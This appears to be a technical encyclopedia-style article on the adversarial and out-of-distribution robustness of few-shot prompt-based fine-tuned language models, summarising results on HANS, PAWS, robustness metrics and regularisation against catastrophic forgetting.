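# Adversarial robustness of few-shot and prompt-based fine-tuned language models

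## What prompt-based fine-tuning is and how its robustness is measured

Prompt-based fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, using a small number of labelled examples. Each input is rewritten as a text with a gap, and the word the model puts in the gap stands for a label. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct word more probable. The method dates from about 2020 and drew attention because, on simple tasks, training on 16 examples per class gave nearly the accuracy that had previously required thousands.

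A robust classifier stays accurate when someone rewords the input to fool it, when a surface clue that worked in the training data stops working, or when the text comes from a new source. High accuracy on ordinary test data is not enough to show that a model is robust. Many of the early experiments on these questions used models from 2018 to 2022, which are small by later standards.

### The pretrained model

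Most of those early models are masked language models, a type that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced. Pretraining needs no labels. A program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and the model predicts the originals from the text on both sides. The network first turns each position in the passage into a vector of numbers, 1,024 in the larger BERT model. It then compares the vector at the masked position with a stored vector for each entry in its vocabulary, about 30,000 for BERT, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Few-shot studies most often use RoBERTa, a later model of the same type whose large version has about 355 million parameters.

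### One film review, three methods

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses as its example the review "No reason to watch it.", whose correct label is negative.

The older method adds a classifier head to the pretrained model. Every input to BERT begins with a special classification symbol, and the vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. The head is a new output layer that multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label to give each label a probability. Training adjusts the head and all the pretrained weights together. For RoBERTa-large with two labels, the head has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 parameters. These are a tiny fraction of the model, but they start out random because they were not pretrained. The head also makes no use of the meaning of label names such as "positive" and "negative", since each label is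 just a row in the matrix.

Prompt-based fine-tuning leaves the head out. It appends a short phrase, so that the input becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." with the mask symbol in the gap. If the model finds "terrible" more probable there than "great", the label is negative. The text wrapped around the input is the template, and the mapping from answer words to labels is the verbalizer. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, gave both a formal definition: a template (they call it a pattern) is a function that turns an input into a text with exactly one mask, and a verbalizer assigns each label its own word from the model's vocabulary. The probability of a label *y* for an input *x* is then

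$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{v(y)} \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{v(y')} \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

Here **h** is the vector at the mask, *v*(*y*) is the answer word for the label, and **w** is the stored vector for that word. The sum runs over the labels only, so other words don't affect the result, even if the model gives "boring" a higher probability than either answer word. Suppose the raw score is 4 for "terrible" and 2 for "great". The probability of the negative label is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88. Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, or about 0.13 here if the negative label is correct. It can change all the pretrained weights but adds no new ones, because the word vectors also come from pretraining. The formula therefore gives usable predictions even before fine-tuning, which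 is the zero-shot case.

The same method works for pairs of sentences. In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, put the gap between the premise and hypothesis: "The actors that danced saw the author? ___, the actors saw the author." The answer words are "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction.

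In-context learning puts labelled examples in the prompt. It changes no weights and adds no parameters, so the examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the approach famous with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that reads from left to right and predicts the next word. For example, one could write "A joy from start to finish. It was great. Two hours I will never get back. It was terrible. No reason to watch it. It was" and let the model continue. GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens, which in practice meant 10 to 100 examples.

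### Why few examples favour the prompt

A handful of labelled examples usually fits more than one task. Schick and Schütze illustrate this with three restaurant comments. The first praises a pizza and has label A, and the second complains that better sushi costs half as much and has label B. The third calls a pizza average and not worth the price. It should get label A if the task is about food and label B if the task is about prices, but the two labelled examples fit either task. A template and a well-chosen pair of answer words supply the information needed to identify the task. With a classifier head, the model has to infer the task from the examples while also learning the head's randomly initialised parameters.

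Gao and colleagues compared a classifier head with prompt-based fine-tuning on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They used RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class (usually written K = 16). Averaged over five random draws of the training data, the classifier head reached 81.4% accuracy and prompt-based fine-tuning 92.7%. The prompt with no training scored 83.6%, slightly better than the head trained on 32 labelled examples. In-context learning scored 84.8%, but this was a weak test because the method depends on scale and the experiment used RoBERTa-large instead of GPT-3. The head reached 95.0% when trained on the full dataset. The gap between the head and prompt-based fine-tuning was wider on SNLI, an NLI dataset, at 48.4% against 77.2%.

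The choice of answer words affects accuracy. When Gao and colleagues reversed the verbalizer, so that "terrible" stood for positive, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 83.2%, barely better than with a classification head. This fits the idea that the prompt works by drawing on what the words already mean. But using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5%, and swapping the two animals lowered accuracy by five points, for which they had no explanation. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than a prompt that makes sense, perhaps from output vectors that pretraining has already shaped.

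The advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning over a classifier head depends on the task and the amount of data. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the head did much better than the prompt, probably because ungrammatical sentences look unlike the pretraining text. The advantage also shrinks with more data. On SNLI, the head caught up with the full method of Gao and colleagues, which also places worked examples in the input, at around 256 examples per class. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, likewise note that prompt-based fine-tuning has no edge over a classifier head once examples are plentiful.

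None of these figures measures robustness, and there are arguments both for and against expecting the prompt to improve it. Brown and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow dataset encourages it to exploit accidental correlations in that dataset. They suggested that a zero-shot model should avoid such correlations unless they also appear in the pretraining text. By this reasoning, a model trained on 32 examples has had little chance to learn them. Utama and colleagues point out that a tiny training set contains few or no counterexamples to a wrong rule, so it does little or nothing to correct a model that starts to follow one. Only experiments can settle the question, and the answer may depend on the type of test.

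### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI. HANS targets three heuristics, surface rules that often give the right label without the intended reasoning.

| Heuristic | What the rule assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
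| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made of its own words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

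Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so a model that follows the overlap rule fails on all three kinds of pair. Training easily produces such a model because the rule works well on ordinary data. In MNLI, a large NLI collection written by crowd workers, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

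For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that always follows the overlap rule answers "entailment" to all 30,000 pairs. It is right on the supporting half and wrong on the contradicting half, so it scores exactly 50%. Random guessing scores about the same, and so does always answering "non-entailment". An overall score near 50% is therefore ambiguous, and one has to look at the two halves separately. The BERT model they fine-tuned on all of MNLI was nearly perfect on the supporting half and far below chance on the contradicting half, with zero accuracy on pairs that merely swap subject and object.

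Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a similar test for paraphrase detection, *PAWS*, from sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in word order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They produced many of the pairs by swapping words automatically and filtering out unnatural results with a language model, and five human raters judged each pair. In PAWS-QQP, the portion drawn from Quora questions, only 31.3% of pairs are true paraphrases, so a model that answers "paraphrase" whenever the words match would score about 31%, not 50% as on HANS. BERT trained on ordinary Quora question pairs scored over 90% on pairs of that kind but 33% on PAWS-QQP, close to the score from word matching alone. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised the score to 85%, so the failure was largely due to gaps in the original training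 data.

### New datasets and adversarial examples

A challenge set can show that a model relies on one particular shortcut, but a good score on HANS doesn't rule out reliance on shortcuts that its makers did not think of. A broader test uses unaltered texts from a different dataset than the one used for training. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that train models on IMDb film reviews and test them on SST-2, or train on general NLI and test on sentence pairs from medicine. Researchers call such test data out-of-distribution (OOD). Nobody designed these data to cause failure, so they are closer to what a deployed model encounters. However, a drop in accuracy has no single explanation. For example, SST-2 contains single sentences and IMDb whole paragraphs, and the difference in length alone can lower accuracy.

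An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model's prediction changes while the true label stays the same. The idea originated in image recognition, where the attacker makes tiny changes to pixel values. Words can't be changed so finely, and replacing even one can change the true label. If a review says "No reason to watch it", changing "reason" to "cause" keeps it negative, but changing "watch" to "skip" makes it positive. It is therefore hard to ensure that attacks on text produce valid examples, which is partly why Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, chose the Adversarial GLUE benchmark, whose examples had been checked by people.

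Robustness on one kind of test may not carry over to others, at least for images, so a result from one kind should not substitute for a result from another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest early comparison, evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. It suggests that resistance to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often transfers little or not at all to natural changes of dataset.

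### Static sets and adaptive attacks

Adversarial tests vary widely in strength. Researchers make a static adversarial set once, usually by attacking a model other than the one being tested, and then reuse it. This makes comparison fair because every model is tested on the same inputs, and it makes human checking practical because the examples only need to be checked once. But the examples target the weaknesses of the models that were attacked to create them, so they may miss other weaknesses in the model being tested.

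In the loose sense, an adaptive attack searches for inputs that fool the specific model being tested. For text, this usually means trying one substitute word after another and checking the model's output until the label changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses a stricter definition, under which the attacker must design the attack after a defence (a method meant to make a model harder to fool) is complete, using full knowledge of it. Running a standard attack program against a new model meets the loose definition but not necessarily the strict one.

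In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks that their inventors described as adaptive. Attacks better fitted to each defence circumvented all thirteen. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. These were mostly image models, and the numbers do not transfer to text, but the same reasoning applies. Holding up on a static test set shows only that a model survived those inputs, and a search that covers the same changes and more can lower measured robustness but not raise it.

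### Three measures that can disagree

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly after an attack. Inputs it got wrong before the attack also count as wrong. When there are several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. For example, if a model is right on 90 of 100 inputs and two attacks each break a different 30 of those, robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 30% by this count.

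Relative drop is the accuracy lost, as a percentage of ordinary accuracy:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{ordinary accuracy} - \text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}} \times 100$$

Nookala and colleagues prefer this measure because it shows how far ordinary accuracy misleads someone who uses it to predict performance under attack. That is reasonable to want to know, but it doesn't show which model performs better under attack.

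| | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Model B | 60% | 48% | 20% |

B is more robust by relative drop, but A is more robust by robust accuracy. A would be the better choice for filtering hostile messages because it classifies more of them correctly. Relative drop favors weak models because they have less accuracy to lose. At the extreme, a coin flip on a balanced two-class task scores 50% both before and after an attack, so its relative drop is zero. The two measures also rank some of the real models that Nookala and colleagues tested in opposite orders.

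Effective robustness is an attempt to take ordinary accuracy out of the comparison. Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on ordinary data, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. They estimated β by fitting a curve through 78 standard image models. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to language: they train each kind of model on training sets of many sizes, and interpolate between the results so as to compare two kinds at equal ordinary accuracy. To return to the invented case, suppose that weaker versions of A, trained on less data, score 45% under attack at the point where their ordinary accuracy is 60%. Model B, with 48%, is then three points better than A's kind at the same level.

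This is the fairest of the three measures for comparing training methods, but it takes many models to compute and depends on which of them count as standard. A method can also score well on it while making models less accurate on the test itself. Taori and colleagues found that image models with adversarial training were on average 6.7 points above the expected line in a test on neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 networks (a common image architecture) trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the plain version.

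## Few-shot fine-tuning and the word-overlap heuristic

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test models trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. Utama and colleagues used it to test whether a model fine-tuned through a prompt on far fewer examples also comes to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. They also tested the prompted model before any fine-tuning, which shows how training changes its answers.

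They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with K = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per label, so the largest training set for a three-label task has 1,536 examples. Because results from such small sets depend heavily on the examples chosen, they drew five random samples for each size and took the median result.

The experiment covered three datasets, each with its own challenge set. Models trained on MNLI were tested on HANS, and models trained on SNLI were tested on the Scramble Test, which Dasgupta and colleagues built in 2018 from simple comparisons. For example, if the premise is "The woman is more cheerful than the man," a hypothesis that repeats it is labeled entailment, and one that swaps the woman and the man is labeled contradiction. Models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, were tested on PAWS.

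### Scores before and after fine-tuning

| Test | Zero-shot | K = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 |

Fine-tuning raised scores on every ordinary test set by more than 30 points and lowered them on every challenge set. The zero-shot model scored higher on HANS than on MNLI, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so random guessing gives about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS.

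Utama and colleagues list the QQP and PAWS scores as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but the PAWS score of 29.6 looks more like an accuracy. If they used the Quora portion of PAWS, a model that always answers "duplicate" has an accuracy of about 31% but an F1 of 48% for that label. On either measure, the fine-tuned model did no better than word matching alone.

The pattern also appeared with other prompts and models. With three other MNLI templates that Gao, Fisch and Chen had generated automatically, HANS scores started between 61.3 and 62.0 and ended between 52.7 and 56.0. RoBERTa-base's score fell from 58.1 to 49.9, and the scores of the two sizes of BERT fell from about 55 to 50.

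The fall of 7.8 points on HANS understates how much RoBERTa-large changed. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS at K = 512, its median accuracy reached 100% on pairs that support the heuristic and dropped below 10% on the counterexamples. The two halves are the same size, so its overall score on this part is at most (100 + 10) / 2 = 55%, little better than chance. If the model was also right on nearly all supporting pairs across HANS as a whole, its score of 54.8% implies an accuracy of about 2 × 54.8 − 100 = 9.6% on the counterexamples.

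### Whether the zero-shot model merely leaned towards "no"

All the counterexamples in HANS are labelled non-entailment, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on them without attending to word order. Fine-tuning would then have removed that bias rather than any real ability.

Two facts support this suspicion. Utama and colleagues scored HANS by adding the probabilities of the neutral and contradiction labels to get the probability of non-entailment, so a model that gave equal probability to "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" would answer "non-entailment" to every pair. Zero-shot RoBERTa-large is also known to favour some labels regardless of the text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that correcting for this improved its performance by 26% across 24 datasets.

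But a bias towards one answer can't explain RoBERTa-large's overall score of 62.6%. A model that answers "non-entailment" to a fraction *q* of pairs, regardless of their content, is right on *q* of the counterexamples and 1 − *q* of the supporting pairs, so it averages 50% for every value of *q*. RoBERTa-large could therefore distinguish the two kinds of pair to some extent before it had seen a labelled example. The overall score doesn't show how far it also favoured "non-entailment", because accuracies of 63% and 62% on the two halves would give about the same average as 85% on the counterexamples and 40% on the supporting pairs.

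Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, ran a similar experiment with BERT and scored the two labels separately:

| BERT | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| K = 32 | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| K = 512 | 100% | 0.1% |

Zero-shot BERT had a slight bias towards "yes", so the sceptical explanation is wrong for this model. For RoBERTa-large, it may explain part of the zero-shot accuracy on counterexamples, but not the 12.6 points above chance.

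These accuracy figures can't show whether fine-tuning removed the model's ability to tell supporting pairs from counterexamples or only shifted its answers toward "Yes". For example, the zero-shot model might give "Yes" a probability of about 0.6 on supporting pairs and 0.4 on counterexamples. If training raises the score of "Yes" for every pair with high word overlap, enough to push both probabilities above 0.5, the model will label all of these pairs as entailment even though it still rates the supporting pairs higher.

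### Forgetting and missing counterexamples

Utama and colleagues describe the decline as catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. They argue that pretraining gives the model useful knowledge about sentence structure, and that fine-tuning damages this knowledge by fitting the weights too closely to a small dataset with almost no counterexamples to the overlap rule.

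Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts in MNLI, a random sample of 1,536 pairs would contain about eight that support the word-overlap heuristic and one that contradicts it. At K = 16, with 48 pairs in all, most samples would contain neither kind.

Eight pairs seem too few to teach a rule so firmly, so the model probably also learns it from pairs that share only some of their words. Rajaee and colleagues found that the predictions of BERT fine-tuned on all of MNLI depend on the degree of overlap. They sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. When the share was at least 80% but below 100%, BERT recognised 92.9% of entailments and 83.0% of non-entailments. When it was above zero but below 20%, BERT recognised 55.5% and 96.7%. Low overlap thus biases the model towards non-entailment, which HANS can't be used to detect because all its pairs have full overlap.

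A larger training set also means more updates to the weights, which might by themselves lower accuracy on HANS counterexamples. To check, Utama and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the number of epochs (passes through the training set) from 10 to 50 at K = 32 and from 1 to 9 at K = 512. Accuracy on the counterexamples fell in the earliest epochs and then levelled off. At their batch size of 8, one pass through the larger set takes 192 steps, the same as 16 passes through the smaller one. After equal numbers of steps, the model trained on the smaller set still scored higher on HANS. They concluded that the amount of data matters more than the number of updates. This fits the explanation that the training data lacks counterexamples better than the idea that repeated updates make the model gradually lose knowledge.

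Small datasets can also produce a shortcut when the model has nothing to forget. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a far larger model than RoBERTa, on 200 arithmetic examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule adds 2 to the first number, and the other subtracts 2 from the second. On new inputs where the rules disagree, the model's answers followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

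Adding counterexamples would not necessarily solve the problem. When Rajaee and colleagues balanced their few-shot training sets for word overlap, the bias shrank only slightly. They also further trained BERT, after full training on MNLI, on about 66,000 pairs that a simple model had failed to learn. This raised accuracy on HANS counterexamples from 29.3% to 55.9%. Removing the pairs that looked like HANS counterexamples made little difference, so the improvement must have come mainly from other hard pairs.

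With enough data, fine-tuning can also leave a model better on HANS than it started. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) report 74.7% for RoBERTa-large trained on the full dataset, against 62.6% zero-shot and 54.8% at K = 512 in the earlier experiment. The setups differ, since the full-data model used a classifier head, but the comparison suggests that the decline Utama and colleagues measured reverses somewhere beyond 512 examples per class, at least in this model.

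### Elastic weight consolidation and its simpler form

If fine-tuning destroys useful knowledge, one remedy is to keep the weights close to their pretrained values. Utama and colleagues started from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017 for training one network on several tasks in turn. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind it. Let *A* be the data from the old task, here pretraining, and *B* the data from the new one. If the two are independent given the weights θ, Bayes' rule gives

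$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the ordinary training loss on the new task. The last term does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the model retains from the old data, but it is far too complicated to compute for a large network.

EWC therefore approximates the middle term near the pretrained weights θ*. If pretraining has reached a peak of this function, the slope there is zero, and the curvature determines how fast the function falls as the weights move away. EWC estimates the curvature for each weight separately and ignores interactions between weights. Changing the sign to turn a probability into a loss, and adding a coefficient λ to set the strength, gives

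$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{FT}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here *L*<sub>FT</sub> is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and *F*ᵢ is the Fisher information of weight *i*. One can estimate *F*ᵢ by running old data through the model and averaging the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. When *F*ᵢ is high, even a small change to the weight would disturb the old predictions, so EWC penalizes changes to that weight more heavily.

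The estimate requires data from the old task. When the original pretraining text is unavailable, researchers can substitute other data, as the Gemma2 experiment did with MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Utama and colleagues avoided needing data by following Chen and colleagues, who proposed in 2020 treating the Fisher information as equal for all weights. λ then absorbs the constant, leaving a plain L2 penalty, the sum of squared distances from the pretrained weights. This takes much less computation, but it gives up the main idea of EWC because it restrains all weights equally, regardless of their importance.

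The full loss, which they call rFT for regularised fine-tuning, is a weighted mixture:

$$L_{\text{rFT}} = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1 - \alpha) \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

They set λ to 5,000 and let α grow during training along an S-shaped curve:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(t - t_0))}$$

In this formula, *t* is the current step, *k* is 0.01 and *t*₀ is 60% of the total number of steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, α starts at 0.002, reaches 0.5 at step 600 and ends at 0.98, so the penalty dominates early on and the task loss dominates later. The factor multiplying the squared distances falls from about 2,500 to 45.

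Because *k* is fixed, α rises only from 0.35 to 0.60 in a short run of 100 steps, and the final factor is still about 1,000. Small training sets usually mean short runs, so the penalty probably restrained these runs more. This may partly explain why rFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was greatest at around K = 32 and levelled off with more data.

### Gains and costs of the penalty

Utama and colleagues compared rFT with freezing the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers and training the rest, which is a cruder way to preserve the pretrained weights. They also trained a standard classifier head. All these results are for K = 512.

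| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| With L2 penalty (rFT) | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Lowest 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Lowest 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
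| Classifier head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

The penalty raised all three challenge scores, by 5.4 points on HANS, 7.5 on PAWS and 5.3 on the Scramble Test. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on MNLI and about half a point on each of the other two datasets. That is a good trade-off, but the penalty restored only about two thirds of the 7.8 points lost on HANS during fine-tuning, and a little over a third of the 22.2 points lost on PAWS and of the 14.6 lost on the Scramble Test. The resulting 60.2% on HANS is still poor. If accuracy on the supporting half stayed near 100%, the model was wrong on about four in five counterexamples.

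Freezing gave mixed results. With 18 layers frozen, the model did slightly better on HANS than with the penalty, but it lost nearly eight points on MNLI, and its Scramble score fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 6 or 12 layers helped on PAWS but gave no useful gain on the other two challenge sets. The HANS gain from freezing 18 layers may also be less impressive than it looks. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which proposes a new method against forgetting and compares it with EWC, points out that a method can reduce forgetting by making the model learn less. A model that has learned less of MNLI has presumably learned less of its shortcuts too.

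The classifier head scored lower than the prompt on every test, but the gaps on the challenge sets were small, at 2.2 points on HANS, 2.8 on PAWS and 0.3 on the Scramble Test. With little data, the head's predictions were close to random and varied widely between samples. As soon as it began to learn the task, it labelled nearly every high-overlap pair as entailment. The prompt therefore gives the model a better starting point, but most of its advantage on the challenge sets is gone by 512 examples per class.

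### Later tests of staying close to the pretrained weights

Experiments from 2026 on newer models suggest that a plain L2 penalty is a weak way to prevent forgetting. They measured the loss of facts, languages or general ability, but not reliance on word overlap, so they do not show how the penalty affects performance on HANS.

The most direct comparison is by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at about 93% early in training, then fell as the model learned the new facts.

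| Method | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The L2 penalty here pulled the weights towards a snapshot from early in fine-tuning rather than towards the original weights. EWC did slightly better than L2, so the information about which weights matter helped, but making its penalty much stronger cut the share of new facts learned to 44.4%. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. Self-distillation leaves the weights free to move and penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, measured against the same early snapshot. Kaplan and colleagues argue that weight penalties fail because they restrain all changes alike, while the damage is concentrated in old facts that the model represents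 similarly to the new ones.

When everything except the attention layers was frozen, the model kept 93.1% of the old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Freezing is therefore useful for teaching a format but doesn't help the model learn new content.

Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found even less benefit from the L2 penalty. When they trained Gemma3-1B to recommend products, its average score on eight language benchmarks fell from 35.7 to 15.5 without the penalty and to 15.8 with it. Their method replaces the weights with the midpoint between the current and original values whenever too many have changed sign. It kept the language score at 29.0, but the right product appeared among the model's top ten suggestions in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their main results include only one penalty strength, so a better-tuned penalty might have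 done more.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) also had success with constraining outputs in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They had the original model generate text, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text during fine-tuning. This removed nearly all forgetting when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware design language. The method also doesn't need pretraining data, the lack of which led Utama and colleagues to drop the Fisher information.

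A study of much smaller models is relevant to interpreting the drop in performance on HANS. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only later. Before that deterioration began, the model recovered French immediately when French text returned to the training data. In a companion experiment with an artificial grammar, an L2 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights protected the representations but did not slow the initial change in output.

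If few-shot NLI works the same way, the early drop on HANS is mostly a change in how the model answers, and the model still retains information about word order. This explanation would fit the epoch experiment, in which the damage appeared immediately and then stopped growing. It fits less well with the partial success of rFT, because the penalty in the grammar experiment had no effect on the fast change. rFT may have partly succeeded because Utama and colleagues applied a strong penalty from the start and gave the task loss little weight until late in training.

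Other remedies don't constrain the weights but change what the model learns from the training data. Korakakis and colleagues identify examples that a small model gets wrong, which tend to be those where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and mix their internal representations with those of ordinary examples that have the same label. With full training datasets, this method raised RoBERTa-large from 74.7% to 80.1% on HANS and from 45.4% to 60.5% on PAWS. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts automatically and then trains against them, raised BERT-base from 9.5% to 54.3% on the lexical-overlap counterexamples in HANS, with large differences between runs. Both methods could use all of MNLI, which contains 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, while a few-shot sample at K = 512 contains about one.

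## Superficial cues after sixteen examples per class

Few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning should avoid most of a dataset's accidental regularities if a few dozen examples are too few to teach them to a model. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested this expectation on word overlap and on clues that a model can use without reading the premise.

### Cues with and without the context

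A context cue works only if the model sees both parts of the input. Word overlap is a context cue, since a model has to see both "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" to detect that they contain the same words. A contextless cue is in the hypothesis alone or, in a multiple-choice task, in the answers alone. The word "not" is a contextless cue if most hypotheses that contain it are contradictions.

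Contextless cues in NLI data come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers received a premise and had to write one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018), the premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker's contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negation is a quick way to contradict a premise, and enough workers used it that it strongly predicts the contradiction label. Data written by language models have similar flaws. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses correctly classified 72% of SNLI test items and 88% of items written by GPT-4.

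### Word overlap after 48 training pairs

Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per label from MNLI or SNLI, using the template and answer words of Gao, Fisch and Chen. They tested the models on HANS and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Training data | Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0% | 9.3% |
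| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6% | 3.9% |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4% | 8.9% |
| MNLI | Average | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8% | 57.0% |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9% | 20.6% |
| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3% | 17.6% |
| SNLI | Average | 91.3% | 31.7% |

The MNLI model answered "entailment" to nearly everything. It scored about 53% overall, slightly below the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues measured at K = 512, after their scores had fallen as K grew. Kavumba and colleagues report no score from before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of this bias came from fine-tuning on the 48 pairs.

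The model's SNLI results differed between heuristics, which the average does not show. On lexical overlap, the model was above chance on both halves, so it was not simply following the rule. However, its 57.0% accuracy on those counterexamples is a very rough estimate, because the standard deviation was 17.8 points over only three runs.

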